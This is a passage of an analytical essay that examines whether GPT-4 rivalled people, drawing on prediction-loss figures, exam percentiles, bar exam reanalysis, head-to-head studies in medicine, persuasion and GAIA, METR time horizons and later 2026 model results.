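Pachocki's view of how AI works is close to the one behind the forum post. He thinks pretraining creates a compressor with abilities that nobody designed and that are hard to predict, and that later training, including reinforcement learning, mostly draws out those abilities. He links the progress of OpenAI's models to a single number, their loss. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate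 steps before it answers. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

These differences look small. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a file of a million tokens would take about 1.43 million bits with GPT-3.5, 1.31 million with GPT-4 and 1.10 million with the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs, only 16% less than with GPT-4. Pachocki argues that small savings might matter a lot because some of the uncertainty in any text is irreducible, like the outcome of a coin toss that someone wrote down, and no predictor can get below that floor. Nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's data. If it were 0.6, GPT-4's avoidable loss would have been 0.31 and the later model's 0.16, a reduction of about half. If it were 0.2, the reduction would have been only about a fifth. The two published losses are consistent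 with either floor, so we can't infer from them how much more intelligent the later model is.

The loss values also had no meaning until people looked at what the models could do. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the jump in mathematics may not have come from the lower loss, since everything about these models was improving at the same time. A loss of 0.76 seems impressive only because mathematicians had spent years on the problems that the model solved. People needed this very human-centred test to interpret the value, even though the formula for loss doesn't refer to human concerns.

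OpenAI's models improved faster after February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the published data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the earlier rate, reducing loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

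The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the acceleration came about because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then two years of ordinary research produced results at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI itself. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely.

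Such an artefact could arise from a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used a new one from GPT-4o onwards, and the published figures may not be adjusted for it. The Nairobi sentence took 31 bits over eleven tokens, a loss of about 2.8 bits per token. If a new tokenizer cut the sentence into ten tokens and the model still needed 31 bits, the loss would rise to 3.1, even though the model predicted the sentence equally well. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that companies avoid this problem by reporting bits per byte of text instead. Microsoft could already make a direct comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819.

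### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied two weeks later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the losses of Anthropic's own models and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

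Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports the figures below, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives them in more detail. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Claude's.

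| Model | Prediction loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their scores on the index are far apart. OpenAI used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but still scores below o1 and o3. Points on the index, like IQ points, have no natural size, so the exact gaps mean little. But the order of the scores shows that prediction loss alone does not determine what a finished model can do.

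Loss clearly matters, though. The models with by far the lowest losses in the table also have the highest scores. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A strong predictor can usually do a lot, but a weaker predictor with better post-training may be able to do more.

Pachocki had already noted, as one weakness of his proposal, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. A predictor has to predict each token immediately, with no chance to write notes or to try an approach and abandon it. Loss therefore measures something like snap judgement, and doesn't test whether a model can solve a hard problem after ten thousand tokens of reasoning.

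The same idea may explain why, in METR's data, loss began to fall much faster in 2026 but broad measures of ability did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. They offered this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than METR's usual reports.

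A very capable model can also have a high loss for a trivial reason. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It might prove theorems and write good software, but it would give almost no probability to "zero" or "size". If it gave one such word a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, that word alone would add 100 bits to its loss, more than three times the total for the whole Nairobi sentence.

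People designed the benchmarks in the capability index, so a defender of the forum post could object that o3 is no more intelligent than GPT-4o, and that reinforcement learning has merely directed the same intelligence towards the things people test. This may be partly true, but it is hard to accept as the full explanation. If one system can solve a problem and another can't, even with plenty of time, they differ in what they can work out, whether or not anybody cares about the problem.

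### What this means for GPT-4

The 2026 data partly support Ward A. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. So with better post-training, a base model that predicted about as well as GPT-4's could support much higher scores than GPT-4 achieved in 2023. On Pachocki's view of post-training, Ward A's suspicion that GPT-4 had hidden abilities looks fairly plausible.

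How good GPT-4 was depends on whether reinforcement learning draws out abilities that a base model already has or teaches it new ones. If it only draws them out, much of o3's skill was in some sense already present in models like GPT-4, and the 2023 exams didn't measure it. Otherwise, o3 learned abilities that GPT-4 lacked. Equal losses can't settle this, because two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes. GPT-4o was also a new model with a different tokenizer, so its loss is only a rough guide to what OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 to do. Even if GPT-4 already had much of o3's skill, that would show only that it was better than its test scores suggested, not that it was better than people.

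Comparing GPT-4 with people on loss would require a human score, and OpenAI's scale has none. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code because it relies on code most to track its progress. It concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. The choice may matter less for later models. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that a model's losses on very different kinds of data predict one another quite well, even across models trained entirely on code and models trained on none. But this relationship was found in models, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for people.

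GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was measured on code, while Shannon's old estimates are for English prose, so comparing them doesn't show whether GPT-4 or a human is better at predicting either kind of text. With natural logarithms, GPT-4's loss is a perplexity of about 2.5, while Shannon's estimates come to between 7 and 60 per token. But code is much more repetitive than prose. A programmer who opens a bracket has to close it, and the same variable names recur. A person who knew the programming language would also have a far lower perplexity on code than on a web page.

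Researchers could get a proper human score by having programmers play Shlegeris and colleagues' two-candidate game on OpenAI's code. GPT-4 would very likely win, but this would only confirm the post's first premise for code. It would not make prediction a measure of intelligence that works for both humans and GPT-4.

There is good reason to think that prediction loss does not measure intelligence. In the perplexity experiment, even a tiny model with two layers predicted text better than people did. If lower loss meant greater intelligence for people and models alike, that model would be more intelligent than the participants, even though it could not have followed the instructions for the game. One could accept this conclusion and say that it sounds absurd only because of human prejudice, but then calling GPT-4 "more intelligent than humans" would not be very interesting, since the same would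 have been true of almost any language model for years.

Kaplan's lower bound fits this case well. Among models of a similar kind, low loss is good evidence of ability. People are an extreme example of high loss with great ability, because they did not learn to think by predicting billions of web pages and do much of their best thinking slowly.

Ward A seems to recognise this, crediting GPT-2 with superhuman prediction but calling only GPT-4 more intelligent than people. The difference at the time was GPT-4's performance at things people work hard to do well.

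## How GPT-4 compared with people at tasks people value

When Ward A wrote that GPT-4 rivals people at the tasks they work hardest on, the main evidence was OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published four weeks earlier. It gives the model's results on 34 exams and contests, many of which people spend months or years preparing for. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these tests. It paid experienced graders to mark the formal essays and estimated a percentile for most scores, meaning the share of human test-takers who did worse. The table below shows some of the best and worst results.

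| Exam or contest | GPT-4's score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| US Biology Olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 | 99th–100th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | 169 of 170 | about 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | 298 of 400 | about 90th |
| SAT Math (college admissions) | 700 of 800 | about 89th |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school exam) | 4 of 5 | 43rd–59th |
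| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

These percentiles compare GPT-4 with very different groups of people. Students reach the biology semifinal by doing well in an earlier round, so beating nearly all of them is impressive. Codeforces users write programs as a competitive hobby, and most adults could not solve any of its problems, so a model in the bottom 5% might still be well above a typical person. But these groups are mostly students, and none of them consists of the top scientists in Ward A's comparison.

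GPT-4 correctly answered 86.4% of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gives a score of 34.5% for non-specialists and estimates 89.8% for experts. The expert figure assumes a specialist for each subject, and nobody specialises in all 57. In 2023 GPT-4 probably had a wider range of exam knowledge than any person, which is the best support for Ward A in the launch results.

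The technical report also supports the idea that this knowledge was a by-product of learning to predict text. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two versions did equally well on average, so at least on these questions, the skill came from pretraining.

### The bar exam and the choice of rivals

The bar exam result got the most attention, partly because GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) starts from GPT-4's score of 298 and examines which test-takers it beat. OpenAI did not explain where its percentile came from. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and the most likely source is an old Illinois chart for the February exam.

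Most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. Repeaters score much lower, so the same 298 points look better against them. Martínez worked out GPT-4's percentile against several other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
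| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, took the average from official figures and estimated the spread from pass rates in New York. On that curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. Of the 69% who pass, the ones below GPT-4 therefore make up 62 − 31 = 31 points, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which fits a score of 300.)

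Even the score of 298 is only partly reliable. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got an accuracy of 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The essay marks are much less reliable. The graders were lawyers from the team that ran the test. They had no official marking scheme and no reported training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They compared those essays with sample "good answers" from Maryland that had no published marks.

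The wording of the instructions mattered too. When Martínez just asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice section right, which put it at about the 48th percentile of people who passed. Worked examples and carefully designed instructions raised its score to 79.5%, or about the 82nd percentile. Ward A wanted to judge models at their smartest, and doing so on this section raises GPT-4's rank by more than 30 percentile points.

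GPT-4 performed about as well on the bar exam overall as a typical newly qualified lawyer, but better on multiple choice and much worse on essays. This is remarkable for a text predictor, but newly qualified lawyers are beginners in their profession.

### What pushes exam scores up

If a model has trained on an exam question and its answer, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI found a minority of the exam questions in GPT-4's training data, so it rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two results. This was a sensible precaution, but a search for copied text can miss reworded questions. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left those results out.

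OpenAI deliberately included some practice problems from GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data. GPT-4 then scored 92% on the benchmark. This also counts against Ward A's second premise. Even if pretraining gives every token the same weight, people choose the text, and here they chose some of it to teach a skill they valued.

New exams avoid the problem of contamination. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) includes a test of GPT-4 on the June 2023 entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, which came out three months after the model. GPT-4 got 49 marks out of 229 on the 65 questions without images, which scales up to about 77 out of 360 for the whole exam. Applicants needed about 70 marks to reach the top 20% and about 97 to reach the top 10%, so GPT-4 would have landed between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The exam is so hard that about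 a fifth of the marks was enough for this. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports a more modest result on a university's own exam. GPT-4 got 24 points out of 40, about the same as the average student, from graders who knew they were marking a model. Contamination may well have raised some of OpenAI's figures, but GPT-4 could clearly do respectably on questions it had never seen.

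Multiple-choice questions also overstate a model's ability. As Mialon and colleagues point out, they give full marks for the right letter even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, whereas an essay shows the reasoning. Guessing is a smaller problem, because people can guess too and a percentile already allows for that. Among first-time takers of the bar exam, GPT-4 scored at the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice section but the 42nd on the essays, which is about what one would expect if some of its right answers came from recognising a familiar pattern. The essays are also closer to lawyers' work, much of which is writing documents.

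An average can also hide failures on easy questions. A person who solves hard problems can nearly always solve the easy ones, so an examiner can roughly infer from a person's score which questions they could answer. GPT-4 was less predictable. It scored 30 on the AMC 10, which means five right answers out of 25. Each question has five options, so blind guessing would do as well on average. On the AMC 12, which is for older pupils, it got ten right. With so few questions, luck may explain some of this. But GPT-4 also failed 10 of 41 "easy" programming problems from the practice site LeetCode while solving 3 of the 45 "hard" ones.

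### GPT-4 and people on the same task

Several research teams gave GPT-4 and people the same task, often with material that was very unlikely to be in its training data. *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani, 2024) used a reading test that clinicians keep private because they use it on patients with brain damage. Its short stories are at the level of an 11-year-old, and each comes with eight yes-or-no questions, some about things the story only implies. Forty healthy adults had answered 93.1% of the questions on five stories correctly. Given 88 questions on 11 stories, GPT-4 answered 82 correctly and declined to commit to an answer on the other six. Its score was 96.6% if a refusal counts as half right and 93.2% if it counts as wrong, and neither score differs significantly from the human one. The people had listened to the stories and had five seconds for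 each answer, whereas GPT-4 could use the text while answering.

Shultz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does considerably better on harder passages than the students they were written for. But for this comparison they reused OpenAI's percentiles for three admission tests, which measure more than reading. They put GPT-4's score on the LSAT, the law school test, at the 97th percentile, excluding questions it had seen in training, while OpenAI's main table puts it at about the 88th. GPT-4 probably does outperform typical applicants, but this comparison isn't independent evidence of that because it uses the same exam results OpenAI reported.

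Ward A had found GPT-4 disappointing at creative work. Haase and Hanel (2023), in *Artificial muses*, asked 100 people and several chatbots for original uses for five everyday objects, a standard test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. They added GPT-4 separately because it came out after they had finished their main analysis. An average of 9.4 people scored higher than GPT-4 on each object: two for pants, 29 for a ball, none for a tyre, three for a fork and 13 for a toothbrush. Only an AI program rated GPT-4's answers, because human raters would probably have guessed where they came from. On the other answers, the program's ratings had agreed closely with human ratings, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.94. GPT-4's training data may have included many human answers to this well-known test, and Haase and Hanel scored only originality, not usefulness.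 Thinking of unusual uses for objects is also very different from writing a good novel.

GPT-4's most impressive result against professionals came from medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six difficult, unpublished cases from real patients. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next tests they would order. Graders who did not know who had written each answer gave physicians with their usual reference tools a median score of 74%. Physicians who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could easily be chance, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

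After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 30, and this was a secondary analysis based on three runs of the model. The marking scheme also rewarded writing down every relevant finding, which probably favours a model that writes quickly and doesn't tire. Other clinicians had already done a large part of the job by examining the patients and summarising what mattered. Goh and colleagues warn against taking the result as a reason to let models diagnose on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, adds that the trial did not test why physicians with access to GPT-4 failed to benefit from its advantage. Even so, GPT-4 did better than qualified physicians at a demanding part of their work, on cases it could not have memorised.

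GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, and measured how far each person's opinion moved. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, education, politics and a few other details, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of cases where there was a difference. Without those details, it had no statistically significant lead over people.

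*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later fixed a calculation error and withdrew the claim that the personal details themselves made a significant difference to GPT-4's performance. GPT-4's opponents were members of the public who had to argue for a randomly assigned side, so we can't tell from the experiment how it would do against a good barrister or salesperson.

GPT-4 did far worse than people on GAIA, a benchmark by Mialon and colleagues. They wrote 466 questions that are simple but tedious, because they thought it was a mistake to keep looking for questions that are harder and harder for people. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Another is how far the fat content of a pictured tub of ice cream is from the federal standard, as reported on Wikipedia in 2020. Answering them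 requires finding the right page or file, taking the right number from it and using it correctly in the next step.

People without special expertise got 92% right. GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons that let it browse the web or run code, got 15%. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) breaks the scores down by difficulty, using the 300 questions whose answers are secret:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
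| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |

Some of this gap reflects the tools rather than the model. The plugins of 2023 were unreliable, and GPT-4 could not open a web page without them. The human score may also be slightly too high, since it comes from the people who checked the questions, and the researchers repaired or removed any question the checkers disagreed on. But the researchers helped GPT-4 too, by choosing suitable plugins for each question by hand. These details are too small to fully explain a gap of 77 points.

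### Tasks that take hours

The GAIA questions took people between 6 and 17 minutes, and the physicians spent about nine minutes on each case, so the two tasks are similar in length. But the physicians' cases came with all the information on one page, and GPT-4 could answer in a single response, whereas GAIA requires a chain of actions in which one early mistake ruins the rest. Most work that people value is more like GAIA in this respect, and takes much longer.

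METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of the tasks a model can handle by how long they take people. The team collected 170 tasks in software and AI research. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A medium one, such as writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes about an hour, and the hardest take a working day or more. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average spent more than 2,500 hours in total attempting most of the tasks against the clock. The researchers used the typical time of those who succeeded as the length of the task, and estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

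Each model then attempted each task about eight times, working alone with access to tools. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the team fitted a curve to that decline:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β controls how steeply success falls, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which may be seconds.

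Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. If the factor for GPT-4 is five, β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts that GPT-4 would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 48 seconds, 9% of hour-long tasks and about 2% of eight-hour tasks.

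The 4-minute figure is rough. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so a model with a 15-minute horizon may be only slightly better than GPT-4. As with the bar exam, the result also depends on which people GPT-4 is compared with. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. GPT-4's horizon would look much shorter if it were based on the times of people who knew the project well.

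METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of work. Within software, models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with no clear feedback. Real projects are usually messier than the test tasks, so these findings don't make GPT-4 a rival to professionals.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. In 12, it kept repeating an action that had already failed. A human programmer who knew as much as GPT-4 would have noticed after the second or third try that something was wrong. In eight others it gave up too early, and only six failed because of faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic. The reasoning model o1 repeated failed actions in only two of 32 failures.

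This also helps to explain the exam results. The multiple-choice half of the 12-hour bar exam has 200 questions in six hours, less than two minutes each. The essay half has six essays of about half an hour each and two longer pieces of about an hour and a half each. GPT-4 did well on the short questions and much less well on the long ones. Exams divide a profession's knowledge into small pieces so that examiners can mark it in a reasonable time, and GPT-4 was best at small, separate pieces.

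### The same kinds of work in late 2026

GPT-4's successors quickly overcame most of these weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. METR (2026) repeated the measurements for 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates mostly fell within the error range of the old ones. On the 165 GAIA questions with public answers, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of 64.8% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. That is more than four times GPT-4's score with plugins, but still well below people's 92%.

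The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of whether AI can do work that people value, because it uses real freelance projects that clients had already paid professionals to complete. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. They counted how often AI agents produced work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

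GPT-4 would almost certainly have scored close to zero, since even the best agent available two and a half years after GPT-4's release failed 39 projects out of 40. The best model of November 2026 scored 41.3%, so it still fell short of the professional on most projects. Full human level is below 100%, because a second freelancer would not match the first on every project, but the index does not give a figure for it. The large gap between the best model and the next two suggests that this kind of ability is recent and not yet common to all leading models.

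AI has improved even more at mathematics. In 2023, GPT-4 did no better than guessing on a contest for 15- and 16-year-olds. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to GeekRadar's article *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

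Contamination, multiple choice and easy marking cannot explain these results. Nobody had an answer to the Poincaré problem that could have leaked into the training data, and a proof has no options to choose from. There is a selection effect because OpenAI published the problems its model solved, but a mathematician's reputation also rests on the problems they solved.

### Whom did GPT-4 rival?

In 2023, GPT-4 did about as well as typical educated people at short written tasks that included all the information needed. It beat most applicants on several admission tests, matched an average computer science student and was about as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public. On written medical cases, it even outscored qualified physicians, most of them early in their careers. It fell short of good specialists at most of their work, and it did worse than people with no special training at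 finding information that took several steps to look up.

Ward A's premise was about the tasks people work *hardest* on, and those are rarely short. People spend months on a lawsuit or a piece of software and years on a theorem. GPT-4 completed only half of the four-minute programming tasks, so it could not rival anyone competent at such long work, however much it knew. Exams made the premise look true because people work very hard to pass them, but most of that work is learning, which GPT-4 had already done in pretraining.

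The premise fits the models of late 2026 much better than it fits GPT-4. They rival the best mathematicians on at least some problems, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. But across freelance work as a whole, the best of them still loses to an ordinary professional more often than not, so it would be too strong even now to say that they rival people at nearly everything people work hard on.

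However, these models support the rest of Ward A's argument less than GPT-4 would have. The argument relied on valued skills appearing as a side effect of learning to predict text, which is largely how GPT-4 achieved its multiple-choice results. Its successors got much of their skill at long tasks from reinforcement learning on problems that people selected, so their success at those tasks is weaker evidence of a large store of untested ability.

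## Whether human-designed tests understate GPT-4

Ward A claims that pretraining gave no special weight to the things people care about, and that GPT-4 matched people on those things anyway. From this, Ward A infers that GPT-4 has a lot of untested ability, and is probably stronger than people, by a wider margin, at the many things they care about less.

If a sprinter who trains only for the 100 metres ties in that event with a decathlete who divides training equally among ten events, the decathlete is very likely better at the other nine. The post uses a similar example, in which a science fiction writer who only wants to write better stories ends up rivalling top scientists by accident, so the stories must be astonishing.

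This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the decathlete has trained equally for all ten events and the sprinter has neglected nine of them. It also doesn't cover abilities outside the ten events, such as swimming.

Exams leave out skills such as moving, handling objects and reading faces. Natural selection shaped these skills in people for far longer than exams have existed, and GPT-4's training hardly covered them. The inference that human-designed tests understate GPT-4 therefore applies only to tasks that people have neglected and GPT-4's training covered. Guessing the ordinary words of web pages is one such task, and language models beat people at it. How many others there are depends on what GPT-4 was trained on.

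### Equal weight per token

The formula for prediction loss gives every token the same weight, so a subject's share of the training depends on how much people wrote about it. Suppose a million tokens of text include 50,000 from medical writing and 50 about the moss on one garden wall. A model that learns enough medicine to reduce its loss by one bit on each medical token reduces its total loss by 50,000 bits, while the same progress on moss reduces it by 50.

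Equal weights also lead a model to learn more from some words in a sentence than from others. Suppose that "rainy" follows "It was a" in one text out of 32. Once a model gives it a probability of 1/32, further training on those words has no overall effect, because texts that continue with "rainy" push the probability up and all the others push it down by the same total amount. The surprise stays at 5 bits unless earlier text gives a clue about the weather. "Kenya" nearly always follows "Nairobi, the capital of", so the model can reduce that surprise almost to zero. A model therefore learns most about the patterns that recur reliably in text. These include plenty of spelling and punctuation, which no exam for adults tests, but also the facts that people thought worth repeating.

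OpenAI also chose the training text. In its technical report, it describes the data only as public material, such as internet data, and material licensed from other providers, and it withheld how it built the dataset. A company presumably pays for text because it expects that text to be more useful than what is free. OpenAI mixed in problems from MATH, another mathematics benchmark, as well as those from GSM-8K. These problems were a tiny fraction of the training, so they can't explain GPT-4's results in law or biology. But outsiders can't tell how far the selection went in other subjects.

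The second premise is therefore true of the formula but not of the training as a whole. GPT-4 was like a decathlete who had trained more for the sprint than for most other events. It probably did have skills that no exam measured, but we can no longer infer from a tie on the exams that those skills were greater than the ones the exams measured.

### What post-training added

Ward A's inference depends on GPT-4's exam results not coming from post-training. OpenAI reports that post-training barely changed the multiple-choice average, which rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on single exams moved in both directions, with chemistry rising from 58% to 72% and microeconomics falling from 90% to 77%. Many of these tests have only a few dozen questions, so chance could explain much of the movement. OpenAI found it difficult to make a fair comparison on essays because a base model has not learned to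 follow instructions.

Post-training made GPT-4 more truthful. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids tempting wrong answers, often ones that people repeat, such as "you can't teach an old dog new tricks". The base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and the post-trained model did much better. The base model's small gain is what one would expect from a model trained to predict text, since a common falsehood is often the most likely continuation.

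Post-training also made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. On a sample of MMLU questions, the base model was very well calibrated, and the post-trained model was considerably less so. Exam marks don't reward calibration, so the exams missed a real ability that training towards human preferences reduced. This is a good but modest example for Ward A, and OpenAI could measure it simply by comparing the model's probabilities with the right answers.

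### Where text is thin

A model might be strong only in subjects where it has seen a lot of text. People write a lot about law, medicine and history, so exams in these subjects would then show GPT-4 at its best, and human-designed tests would *overstate* its ability. Ward A's inference implies that GPT-4's lead over people grows in subjects further from human concerns, but if its strength depends on the amount of text, its lead would shrink in subjects with little text.

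OpenAI's tests in other languages count against a simple version of this view. OpenAI translated MMLU into other languages by machine. In 24 of the 26 languages it considered, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which have far less text, GPT-4 beat the best earlier results in English. The translations sometimes kept names in English, which may have helped, and the questions were still about subjects that English texts cover thoroughly. The result shows that GPT-4 could carry knowledge from one language to another, but not how it would do on a subject that hardly anyone has written about.

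Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute over letter puzzles. Webb and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell then used reordered alphabets. If the alphabet runs G, T, A, R, W, C, K, P, then GTA becomes GTW, and RWC becomes RWP. The rule is the same, but the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

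Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. A person can look back at the printed alphabet and step along it. The models' errors might therefore come from miscounting rather than from failing to see the analogy. That is a fair defence of the models' reasoning, but it doesn't help Ward A much, because the ordinary alphabet appears all over the web and the shuffled ones almost nowhere, and the models did worse on the shuffled ones.

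### Tests that failed the animals

Ward A compares the usual notion of generality to the old belief that birds were dumb, and animal research offers the best precedent for the post's complaint. In an interview for Scientific American's *Different Minds* (2016), the primatologist Frans de Waal described how gibbons came to look stupid. Experimenters laid out several strings, one of them attached to food, and waited for the gibbons to pick up the right one. The gibbons did nothing. Their hands are made for hanging from branches, and when Ben Beck arranged the strings so that the animals could grasp them, they did as well as other primates.

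Elephants had similarly done badly at insight problems, in which an animal has to find a solution without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. They hung fruit on a bamboo branch just out of reach and left sticks and a movable object to stand on in the yard. The two females had 28 sessions between them and never used the sticks or the object. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, also ignored the sticks, but in his seventh session he rolled a large plastic cube under the branch, stood on it with his front feet and took the food.

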